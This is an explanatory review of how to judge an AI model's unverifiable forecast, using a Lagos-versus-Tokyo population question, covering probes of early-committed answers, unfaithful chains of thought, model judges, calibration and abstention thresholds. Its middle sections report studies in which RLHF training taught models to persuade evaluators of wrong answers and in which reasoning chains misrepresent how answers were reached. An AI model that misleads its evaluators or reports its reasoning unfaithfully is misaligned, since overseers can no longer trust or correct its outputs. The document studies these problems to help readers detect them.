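Lagos and Tokyo are both familiar names. If the same mechanism operates on forecasts, that familiarity could make a model less likely to decline, even though it does not reveal how many people will live in either city in 2060. This is only a conjecture, because Lindsey and colleagues did not test forecasts. But it suggests that an editor should not take the fact that a model answers as evidence that it has relevant information.

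### Whether any of this works on the Lagos question

In principle, a researcher can train a probe on questions that nobody can check, because the probe can learn to predict the model's own final answer, which is known even if nobody knows the correct one. Cox and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues both trained their probes on this target. A researcher could collect thousands of the model's yes-or-no forecasts about pairs of cities, label the activations with the model's final answers, train a probe on them, and apply it to the forecast about Lagos and Tokyo.

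Nearly all the evidence comes from questions with a short list of possible answers and a known correct one. Boppana and colleagues trained probes on general exam questions that also worked on hard science questions, but both sets offered four options. Scalena and colleagues trained probes on competition mathematics to detect whether an answer had settled. These probes transferred to logic puzzles and science questions, though with one model they signalled too early in up to 21% of chains. It is still an assumption that a probe would work as well on an open-ended forecast.

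A small study by Jo (2026), *Committed Before Reasoning*, shows how a method can fail when the possible answers are not fixed in advance. Without planting a hint, Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. Driving is the only sensible answer, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts.

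Jo then used a second model, which other researchers had trained to answer ordinary-language questions about activations. Just before Qwen gave its recommendation, this second model read "walk" in 15 of 22 cases (68%), compared with 17% on unrelated text. It also read "walk" at that stage in five of the six chains that ended in "drive". But the result depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. In a check on 16 cases where Qwen was already writing "walk", asking "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" produced the right reading 11 times. Asking what answer the model was going to give, without naming the options, did so only twice. The figures are rough because there were so few cases, but a researcher who got no clear reading for Lagos could not conclude that the model was undecided.

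Suppose a well-tested probe puts the chance that the model will answer yes at 92% before it has written anything about Lagos (the numbers here are invented). The editor should then stop counting the five steps as independent support, though they might still describe the model's reasons correctly. If the probability instead starts at 50% and rises to 92% at step 3, the calculation probably helped produce the answer. The answer could be wrong in both cases, because the probe detects what the model is set to say and adds no information about 2060 beyond what the model already has.

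The editor can't run these tests on a commercial model because they require its weights, but she may not lose much. In the experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, making the model answer immediately showed the same contrast between recall and science questions as the probe did. She can therefore get a rough idea of whether the model was already leaning towards yes from her own comparison of its answers with and without reasoning.

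## Having people or other models judge the reasoning

Most people who get an answer from a language model run none of these tests. They read the reasoning and decide whether it convinces them. This works only if reasoning tends to look worse when the answer is wrong. Researchers have tested for this difference with both human readers and language models as judges. They usually need to know the right answers to score a judge, so most of the evidence comes from questions whose answers can be checked.

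### How well an explanation exposes a wrong answer

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines error verifiability as how well an explanation lets a reader tell whether the answer is correct. A good explanation helps the reader accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Counting how often readers judge correctly would be a poor measure of this, because if a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer will score 90% without reading any explanations.

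To avoid this, the researchers collect two judgements of each answer, one made from the answer alone and one made with the explanation as well. They sort the answers into four groups and calculate how often the judgement made with the explanation is correct in each group. The percentages here are invented.

| The answer is | Judgement from the answer alone | Correct judgements with the explanation |
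|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | 95% |
| Right | Reject | 80% |
| Wrong | Reject | 60% |
| Wrong | Accept | 25% |

The score is the average of the four groups, here 65%. A reader who accepts everything gets 100% in the top two groups and 0% in the bottom two, for a score of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The last group matters most to the atlas editor because it contains the wrong answers that sounded right from the start.

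Zhu and colleagues tried this on 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading. The students judged a model's answers to problems from a set of 40 at the level of a school mathematics competition, and half of the answers in the set were wrong. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight with explanations. They judged correctly 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is four judgements out of 152, so the explanations probably did no harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

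Three small language models judged the same answers. When they had to respond immediately, they were right 55.0% of the time if they saw only the answer and 84.8% of the time if they also saw the explanation. Zhu and colleagues conclude that explanations help readers who could not have judged the answer unaided. This is plausible, but the experiment exaggerates the benefit because the researchers picked the 40 problems so that such quick judgements would be wrong on about half of them. When the models could reason first, they reached 85.0% without any explanation.

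The editor can't work out the population of Lagos in 2060 for herself, so she is more like the hurried models than the students. But a solution to a mathematics problem contains most of what a reader needs to check it, while the Lagos chain uses a growth rate of 3% a year without giving evidence for it.

In several earlier experiments cited by Zhu and colleagues, explanations made people agree with the AI more often whether or not it was right. In a study they cite by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), even explanations that added no information could raise people's confidence in wrong answers. When other researchers tried to make people think harder before accepting an answer, people relied on AI less overall but did not get better at choosing when to rely on it.

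People also misread how the steps of a chain of thought are related. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy et al., 2025) asked people which earlier step had influenced a later one and compared their answers with the results of altering the text. Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. A reader of the Lagos chain will naturally assume that the 36 million in step 3 comes from the growth rate in step 2, and may be wrong even though the arithmetic fits.

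### How wrong answers become more convincing

Training can make answers look better without making them more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback and gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The training made the models better at convincing the judges but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming problems.

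Zhu and colleagues found a milder version of this when they followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3.1, through its training. They looked at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that model judges had accepted when shown only the answer. After supervised fine-tuning, the judges rejected 71.7% of these answers when they also saw the model's explanation. That figure fell to 60.2% after a later stage in which the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

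Zhu and colleagues also compared seven models and found that the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest error verifiability, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. They suspect that fluent writing hides the mistakes. A simpler explanation is that better models stop making obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain are hard to spot however they are written. In either case, readers who have learned to catch an older model's errors should expect to miss more of a newer model's.

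Convincing reasoning can also make several models agree on a wrong answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took one model's chain of thought, used another model to delete any statement of the answer, and inserted the result into other models in place of their own reasoning. On medical calculations, five open models agreed with one another about 25% of the time without shared reasoning and up to 66% of the time with it. Some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. Reasoning from the weakest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 43% to 24%.

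Reinforcement learning strengthened this effect in a small DeepSeek model. Agreement among the models that read its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, while their average accuracy stayed at about 30%. With a small Llama model, both rose. Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated chains of thought for clarity and similar qualities, and their ratings followed agreement between models more closely than they followed accuracy. That last result is tentative because there were only four kinds of chain to compare.

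If the editor shows the Lagos chain to a second model and it also answers yes, that answer is not independent of the chain. She should ask the second model the question before showing it the chain.

### Which rewrites help a reader

Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations in five ways without changing the answers. Three of the rewrites changed only the style. In the fourth, a model compared the explanation with other answers to the same question and added any disagreements as doubts. In the fifth, a stronger model checked each factual claim, and the new explanation pointed out the claims that model had flagged. The table gives the change in the error verifiability score, in percentage points, as a range across three small models. Before rewriting, these models scored between 62.5% and 77.8%, with model judges as the readers.

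| Rewrite | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Exams in many subjects | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal wording | −4.0 to −1.5 | −0.3 to +2.8 | +0.9 to +2.9 | −1.1 to +0.9 |
| Numbered steps | −4.7 to −1.7 | −1.0 to +3.0 | +0.2 to +3.7 | −1.4 to +2.2 |
| Simpler language | −8.0 to −5.8 | −1.7 to +2.0 | 0.0 to +4.3 | −1.1 to +2.6 |
| Comparison with other answers | +2.7 to +8.3 | +2.4 to +6.1 | 0.0 to +3.6 | −6.9 to +0.7 |
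| Fact check by a stronger model | not tried | not tried | +4.5 to +8.6 | +2.6 to +6.9 |

Changing the style of the explanations helped little, and on school mathematics it made mistakes harder to notice. Making the least confident explanations sound unsure hardly helped. The useful rewrites added information from outside the original explanation. Comparing a model's answers to the same question worked in mathematics, where a slip in one attempt is likely to produce an answer that conflicts with another. It did not work reliably on factual questions, perhaps because a model that has a fact wrong may repeat it in every answer.

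Asking for a tidier or simpler version of the five steps therefore won't help with the Lagos question. Checking the premises one by one is more promising, although it helped only modestly in this experiment, even with a capable fact checker.

### Model judges and hard physics

A language model can read faster than the editor and knows more about most subjects, so she might ask one to check the chain. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, using physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems. Three leading models wrote 237 solutions to 79 questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the solutions, AI models did so in all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. They found that 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a mistake and a wrong answer, and 24 had a mistake but still reached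 the right answer.

Eight models then judged the solutions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written a third of them. At first they saw only the question and the solution, much as a judge of the Lagos forecast would. The table shows results for six of the eight judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions that a judge flagged and the share of sound ones that it passed, so guessing would score about 50%.

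| Judge | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 46% | 59.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 63.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 10% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 79.5% |
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 84.4% |

DeepSeek-V4 Flash flagged nearly every faulty solution, but only because it flagged almost every solution. Fable 5's flags were nearly always correct, but about 19% of the solutions it passed contained a mistake.

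Finding the mistake was harder than noticing that there was one. On average, the eight judges found the first false step in 26% of the faulty solutions. People find this hard too. When the physicists and the AI models that labelled the solutions both named a false step, they chose the same one only about half the time.

#### Giving the judge an answer to compare with

Researchers testing model judges often give them the correct answer. When Yeadon and colleagues did so, average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. Nearly all of the improvement in catching mistakes came from solutions with a wrong final answer, which a judge can reject without following the argument. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained a mistake, the judges showed no sign of improvement, although the prompt warned that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. Most of those mistakes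 were harmless, and only two of the 24 solutions had no valid argument for their answer.

The researchers then gave seven of the judges 82 faulty solutions and presented each solution's own wrong answer as the known correct one. The judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% with no answer to 27% with the wrong one, and Fable 5's fell from 83% to 19%. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact mistake when it had no answer. When told that the wrong answer was correct, the judges passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

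The judges could also be misled in the opposite direction. When the researchers gave them a wrong answer to compare with sound solutions, the share of solutions they flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judges claimed to have found the error in an intermediate step, where the reference labels showed none.

Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that giving weight to a trustworthy answer is reasonable, but the judge's comments then mostly reflect the argument's conclusion while appearing to examine its reasoning. An editor who writes "A demographer has confirmed that Lagos will overtake Tokyo. Is this reasoning correct?" is likely to get a lenient reading. A judge that would itself predict that Lagos will overtake Tokyo may be lenient without being told so, though this experiment did not test that. Published scores for judges that were given the right answer will also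 overstate how well they would judge a forecast for 2060.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning in a single case

A judge can also look for signs that the reasoning is unfaithful. Most faithfulness research reports averages over many chains, but the editor wants to know about the one she is reading. Shen and colleagues used their collection of expert-labelled chains to compare eleven ways of deciding whether a single chain is faithful, including dependence tests, measures based on token probabilities, and model judges.

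They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the method flags. For three of the methods and for random guessing, the table shows each one's average F1 over their four question sets.

| Model that wrote the chain | Random guessing | Adding a mistake | Judge of single steps | Judge of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
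| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 57 | 67 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 47 | 62 | 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 | 35 | 51 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 40 | 39 | 47 |

The judge that read the whole chain did best for all four models. The judge that assessed single steps did worse. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the judge treating mistakes as signs of unfaithfulness, even though a model may faithfully report a mistaken argument.

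The model judges had an advantage in this comparison because the experts had labelled the chains from signs in the text, and the judges read the same text. A dependence test measures something the experts could not see, so it may lose points for disagreeing with the experts where they were wrong. A high score means that the judge agrees with two careful readers, who may have misjudged what happened inside the model.

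Shen and colleagues also conclude from the lower F1 scores for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini that stronger models write more deceptive chains. But those two models produced fewer unfaithful chains, which lowers F1 even for random guessing. The best judge beat guessing by 31 to 34 points for the first three models, including GPT-4o-mini, and by 24 for Gemini. This is some evidence that Gemini's chains are harder to judge, but not that GPT-4o-mini's are.

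The conclusion that unfaithfulness is harder to detect on knowledge-heavy questions is better supported. The best judge beat guessing by about 35 points on logic and mathematics, but by about 25 on general facts and biology. Unfaithful reasoning also appeared in 74% of chains on unfamiliar biology questions, compared with 20% on familiar ones. A forecast about Lagos presents both difficulties, because it depends on knowledge and goes beyond anything a model could have been trained on.

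### When experts cannot agree either

Unlike physics problems, which have right answers, many unverifiable claims concern matters on which informed people differ. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on such matters using AI safety research proposals. Nobody can say for certain which of two proposals is better, so the paper compares the models' judgments with those of experienced researchers.

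Even getting usable labels was difficult. Baig and colleagues describe how ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When they worked alone, one researcher's preferences matched another's only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and others came from misreading the text. After discussion, the preferences a researcher held with strong confidence matched those of researchers outside that discussion 68% of the time.

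For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of pairs with a lot of reasoning, but only 48% at its lowest effort setting. Nearly all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing.

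Even Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so it is hard to say which models are better at this task, as Baig and colleagues point out.

Reading the models' justifications revealed two faults that could affect any judge. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, though they were instructed not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A judge of the Lagos chain may similarly reward it for answering the question directly, when the better response was to say that the question is too vague.

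The 77% figure for people applies to pairs chosen because one researcher had a strong and clear preference, so people would do worse on typical pairs. The labels are also opinions, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. A commenter on *TASTE*'s page on the forum LessWrong objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, while the model used few tokens and could not search the web.

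A judge's strictness can depend heavily on its instructions. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), another test built on research proposals, Llama-3.3-70B recognised only 5.4% of the proposals experts considered unsound and accepted all those they considered sound. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. The same model flagged nearly half of the sound physics solutions in the study by Yeadon and colleagues. A verdict of "looks sound" therefore means little unless the editor knows how often that judge objects when given that prompt.

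### Systems that depend on someone reading the reasoning

Many researchers have built systems on the assumption that a chain of thought shows what the model did. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning. They had GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper and classify how much the work relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation.

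In 18.6% of the papers, the main method relied on the chain of thought, for example by reading it to diagnose a model's errors. Another 3.1% relied on it for safety, such as human oversight or detecting deception. The combined share, 21.7%, did not fall over the period. A further 15.2% presented the chain to people as an explanation without relying on it for anything else.

Reliance was more common in some fields where mistakes are dangerous. Barez and colleagues found it in 14 of 35 medical papers, 14 of 37 on autonomous robots, and 3 of 13 on law and finance. They added automated and manual checks for these fields, but the numbers are small, especially for law and finance. Some of the medical systems estimate the risk of lung cancer from a scan and then write out step-by-step reasons for the estimate. A doctor who cannot tell from the scan whether the estimate is right is in much the same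 position as the atlas editor, but with far more at stake.

### What a judge can do without knowing the answer

A judge of an unverifiable claim can still look for contradictions, steps that do not follow, and factual premises that someone can check separately. A careful judge should find these in the Lagos chain.

| Step | What to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lagos has 17 million inhabitants and Tokyo 33 million | The source and definition behind each figure | Both are published, but they use different definitions of a city |
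| 2. Lagos grows by 3% a year | Published projections | This fits the OECD group's projection but is about three times the rate implied by the UN's |
| 3. Lagos reaches 36 million in 25 years | The arithmetic | Correct: 17 × 1.03²⁵ is 35.6 |
| 4. Tokyo falls to 31 million | Published projections | This agrees with the UN's figure for 2050 |
| 5. Lagos overtakes Tokyo | Whether it follows from the other steps | Only if all the figures use one definition |

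None of these checks requires anyone to know what will happen by 2060, and the editor can confirm the results herself. If a judge objects that step 1 mixes two definitions, she can look them up, so the judge's reliability no longer matters. If it replies only that the reasoning is convincing, she has nothing to look up and has to trust the model.

The experiments suggest some precautions. She should not tell the judge which answer she expects or what an expert thinks. She should ask it to name the first step that is false or unsupported and to give a source. She should then check the neighbouring steps too, since judges often notice an error but attribute it to the wrong step. She can also plant a mistake in a copy of the chain, such as 46 million instead of 36 million in step 3, to see whether the judge catches it. A judge that misses a simple arithmetical error is unlikely to notice a mismatch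 between definitions. A judge that objects to every step, including the planted error, is no more useful.

Once the judge finds the mismatch, it can redo the calculation with one definition throughout. With the UN's figures, the same five steps lead to the answer "no". The editor still has to decide whether the UN's definition of a city matches what her readers have in mind.

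## Estimating confidence and setting a threshold for answering

Once the editor has chosen a definition of a city, she needs an estimate of how likely the model's answer is to be right and a threshold for printing it. Researchers estimate a model's confidence by asking the model how confident it is, by sampling many answers and measuring how well they agree, or by reading the confidence from the model's activations.

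### Asking the model

The easiest method is to have the model add a probability to its answer, which works with any product. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers given with higher stated confidence were more often correct, especially for reasoning models, but that stated confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the task. Models also round their figures, as people do. Non-reasoning models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, and reasoning models in 61.1%. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that even reasoning models seldom state a confidence below 55%. If a model gives 80% confidence for a claim about Lagos, the figure may partly reflect a tendency to give round, high numbers.

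The meaning of a confidence figure also depends on when the editor asks for it. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before and after reasoning as different quantities. Before reasoning, the figure estimates whether the model can solve the question, so researchers should compare it with the share of many attempts that succeed. After reasoning, it estimates whether one particular answer is right. Suppose a model gives 50% before it writes anything about Lagos and 85% afterwards. The 35-point increase came from the five reasoning steps, and the editor already knows that one of them mixes two definitions of a city.

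### Sampling answers and measuring agreement

She can also ask the same question many times, in separate conversations, and count the answers. A simple count is awkward when the answers are sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" look different and mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by counting meanings:

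1. The model answers the question several times (ten in their main experiments).
2. A second model compares the answers. If each of two answers implies the other, they go into the same group.
3. The researchers calculate the entropy of the groups.

If *P*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls into group *c*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) log₂ *P*(*c*).

The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. Someone who cannot see the model's token probabilities can use the share of answers in each group as *P*(*c*), which worked about as well in the experiments.

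Suppose the editor asks about Lagos 20 times and gets 14 yeses and 6 noes (invented numbers). The shares are 0.7 and 0.3, so the semantic entropy is

−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits.

The entropy is 0 bits if all twenty answers agree, 0.29 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly. A 14 to 6 majority has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so it is much closer to an even split than it sounds. Twenty samples is also a small number, and if she kept asking, the share of yeses could settle anywhere from about 48% to 86%.

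Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. They scored it by AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, while entropy calculated from the exact wording scored 0.691. A third method, which shows the model its own sampled answers and takes the probability that it would call the main one true, scored 0.698. The models are now very old (LLaMA 2 was among them), and a method that scores 0.790 still misses many errors.

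The method detects answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which the researchers call confabulations. When they asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. The method misses consistent errors, because a model that wrongly answers yes 20 times out of 20 has an entropy of 0.

High entropy can also come from an ambiguous question. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, so the method wrongly classified the answers as a confabulation. The 14–6 split about Lagos might similarly come from the undefined city boundary, so the editor should define the boundary and sample again before concluding that the model is unsure.

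### Reading confidence from activations

A confidence probe predicts whether a model's answer is right, whereas the probes described so far predict which answer the model will give. Training a confidence probe therefore requires questions with known answers. Farquhar and colleagues built one from the model's final hidden state, and it averaged 0.687. It did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another.

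Other methods discard chains in which the model assigned low probabilities to the tokens it wrote. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that much of what these filters detect is chain length, since a model's shorter chains are more often correct. Counting tokens would have given much of the same information on the chains studied.

### What calibration means and how researchers measure it

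A confidence of 70% is useful only if about 70% of the answers given with that confidence are right. This agreement is called calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with an example that goes back to the statistician A. P. Dawid. It should rain on about 70% of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other figure she gives.

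To measure calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group with its accuracy. Here is an invented model with 200 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 72% | 18 points too confident |
| 60% | 100 | 68% | 8 points too cautious |

The expected calibration error is the average size of the differences, weighted by the number of answers:

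½ × 18 + ½ × 8 = 13 points.

The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus average accuracy, which here is 75% − 70% = 5 percentage points. It is smaller because the two differences partly cancel.

A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of 0, but its confidence can't help anyone tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates the two, or the Brier score, which depends on both calibration and separation.

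Agreement between samples also needs calibrating. The 14 yeses out of 20 describe how the model behaves, and estimating the probability that yes is true requires a record of how often the majority answer was right on other questions. If it was right in only 60% of earlier cases with a 14–6 split, the editor should use 60%.

### Whether longer reasoning improves confidence

Results from 2025 and 2026 conflict on how more reasoning affects calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* found that reasoning models become better calibrated as their chain of thought unfolds, and that their advantage over ordinary models grows with model size. Forcing them to think for longer than usual did not reliably improve calibration further.

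*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found the opposite on questions closer to the Lagos forecast. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to predict how much confidence experts had placed in statements from the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate change, and IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency. Without reasoning, its predictions were on average 6% too high for the IPCC statements and 15.6% too high for the IARC ones. With a thinking budget of a few hundred tokens, they were 21.3% and 35.6% too high. The predictions were compared with expert judgement rather than the truth, but many unverifiable claims have no better standard.

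In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), deeper reasoning made models more confident in answers that stayed wrong. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Part of this analysis used only questions that the models got wrong at every setting, where any rise in confidence counts as worse calibration. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions that models get right after reasoning longer.

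The length of the text is probably not the cause. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer chains had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. This would be expected if models write more on hard questions and their stated confidence partly reflects the difficulty. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between changes in length and changes in confidence.

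*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) offers a better explanation, based on models that answer questions about images. As the reasoning approaches a conclusion, it makes the words of that conclusion more probable, whether or not the conclusion is true. In the Lagos chain, for example, almost any model will give "yes" a probability close to 100% after "So Lagos will overtake Tokyo before 2060", so a confidence estimate taken from the token probabilities at that point is nearly worthless.

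Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, give a similar account, in which a model settles on a hypothesis early and then writes text that supports it. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence is poor. They used 47 trick questions and had results at several reasoning budgets for only one model, which has 8 billion parameters. They also report an overconfidence gap above 25 points at every budget, but a calibration error of only 1.5 points at the largest budget. By their own definitions, the error cannot be smaller than the gap, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

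One explanation for these results is that more reasoning helps when the model can work out the answer, and otherwise mostly adds arguments for the answer it was already likely to give. No study has tested this directly. If it is right, a rise in the model's confidence after longer reasoning gives the editor no reason to trust the Lagos forecast more.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Models tend to be well calibrated after their first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at that stage and less so after reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) blame the loss of calibration on rewards that give a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. These rewards never penalise a guess, so they don't teach a model to show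 when it is guessing.

Their remedy is to have the model state a confidence *q* after its reasoning, and to subtract a Brier score from the reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 |

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². This is largest when *q* = *p*, so the model gets the most reward by stating the true probability. The average reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues report that the method improved both accuracy and calibration. *CALIBER*, which trains confidence both before and after reasoning,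 also improved calibration with little loss of performance.

A single confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show which parts are uncertain. In the Lagos chain, the arithmetic might warrant 95% confidence and the growth rate 40%. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained models to split a long answer into separate claims and give each its own confidence. A program labeled the claims right or wrong by checking them against evidence from web searches.

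When they rewarded correct claims and good calibration at the same time, the training failed. As the model's claims improved, it could get more reward by being confident about everything, and about 95% of its confidence figures ended up above 0.9. They got better results by training for the two aims separately. First they showed the model pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence figures, and trained it to prefer the better calibrated one. Then they rewarded correct claims without letting that reward affect the confidence figures.

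With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AUROC on one set of general requests from 0.541, hardly better than chance, to 0.667. The share of correct claims reached 84.4%, compared with 77.1% for an earlier method that rewarded accuracy. A user can set a confidence threshold and drop every claim below it, which makes the remaining text more accurate but less complete. An AUROC of 0.667 is still weak, though, because a wrong claim will have higher confidence than a right one about a third of the time.

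Confidence in each claim is also different from confidence in the conclusion. If the Lagos forecast depends on all five steps, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose the editor now has a calibrated confidence. Whether she should print the answer depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Let a right answer earn 1 point, abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose *L* points. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, printing it earns on average

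*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Kalai and colleagues choose the penalty *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. Printing then beats abstaining when

*p* > (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right is greater than *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) If the editor's confidence in yes is 0.70, printing yes scores on average 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20, so she should leave the answer out. Printing no would be far worse, since her confidence in no is only 0.30. If her confidence in yes were 0.80, printing yes would score on average 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = +0.20.

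She can also calculate the threshold from the penalty, using *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). For her, an error that stays in classrooms for ten years might cancel out the value of nine interesting facts, which makes *t* = 0.9. In a pub quiz, where a wrong answer loses about as much as a right one gains, *t* is 0.5. If a quiz question has only two possible answers, she should nearly always answer, since one of them almost always has a probability above 0.5.

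The rule is usually named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed recognition systems that may reject an unclear input instead of classifying it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *d* for a rejection, the system should reject whenever its best guess has a probability below 1 − *d*. The editor's scoring gives an equivalent rule. An abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores 1 + *t*/(1 − *t*), or 1/(1 − *t*), points less. The penalty for abstaining is therefore 1 − *t* times the penalty for an error, so *d* = 1 − *t* and the threshold is again *t*. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of inputs.

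The rule leaves out the editor's third option, a qualified answer. "By the UN's definition, Lagos is not expected to overtake Tokyo" is a different claim from a plain yes or no, and its probability may be well above *t* even when the plain answer's is below *t*.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set the penalty for a wrong answer at 0. This makes *t* 0 too, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a major reason why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Developers choose and tune models by their scores on such tests, which favors models that guess when unsure. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit.

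*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature* in 2026, compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below show each model's points per 100 questions, first with no penalty for a wrong answer and then with a 1-point penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
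|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone o4-mini looks better, although it was wrong nearly four times as often.

One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering.

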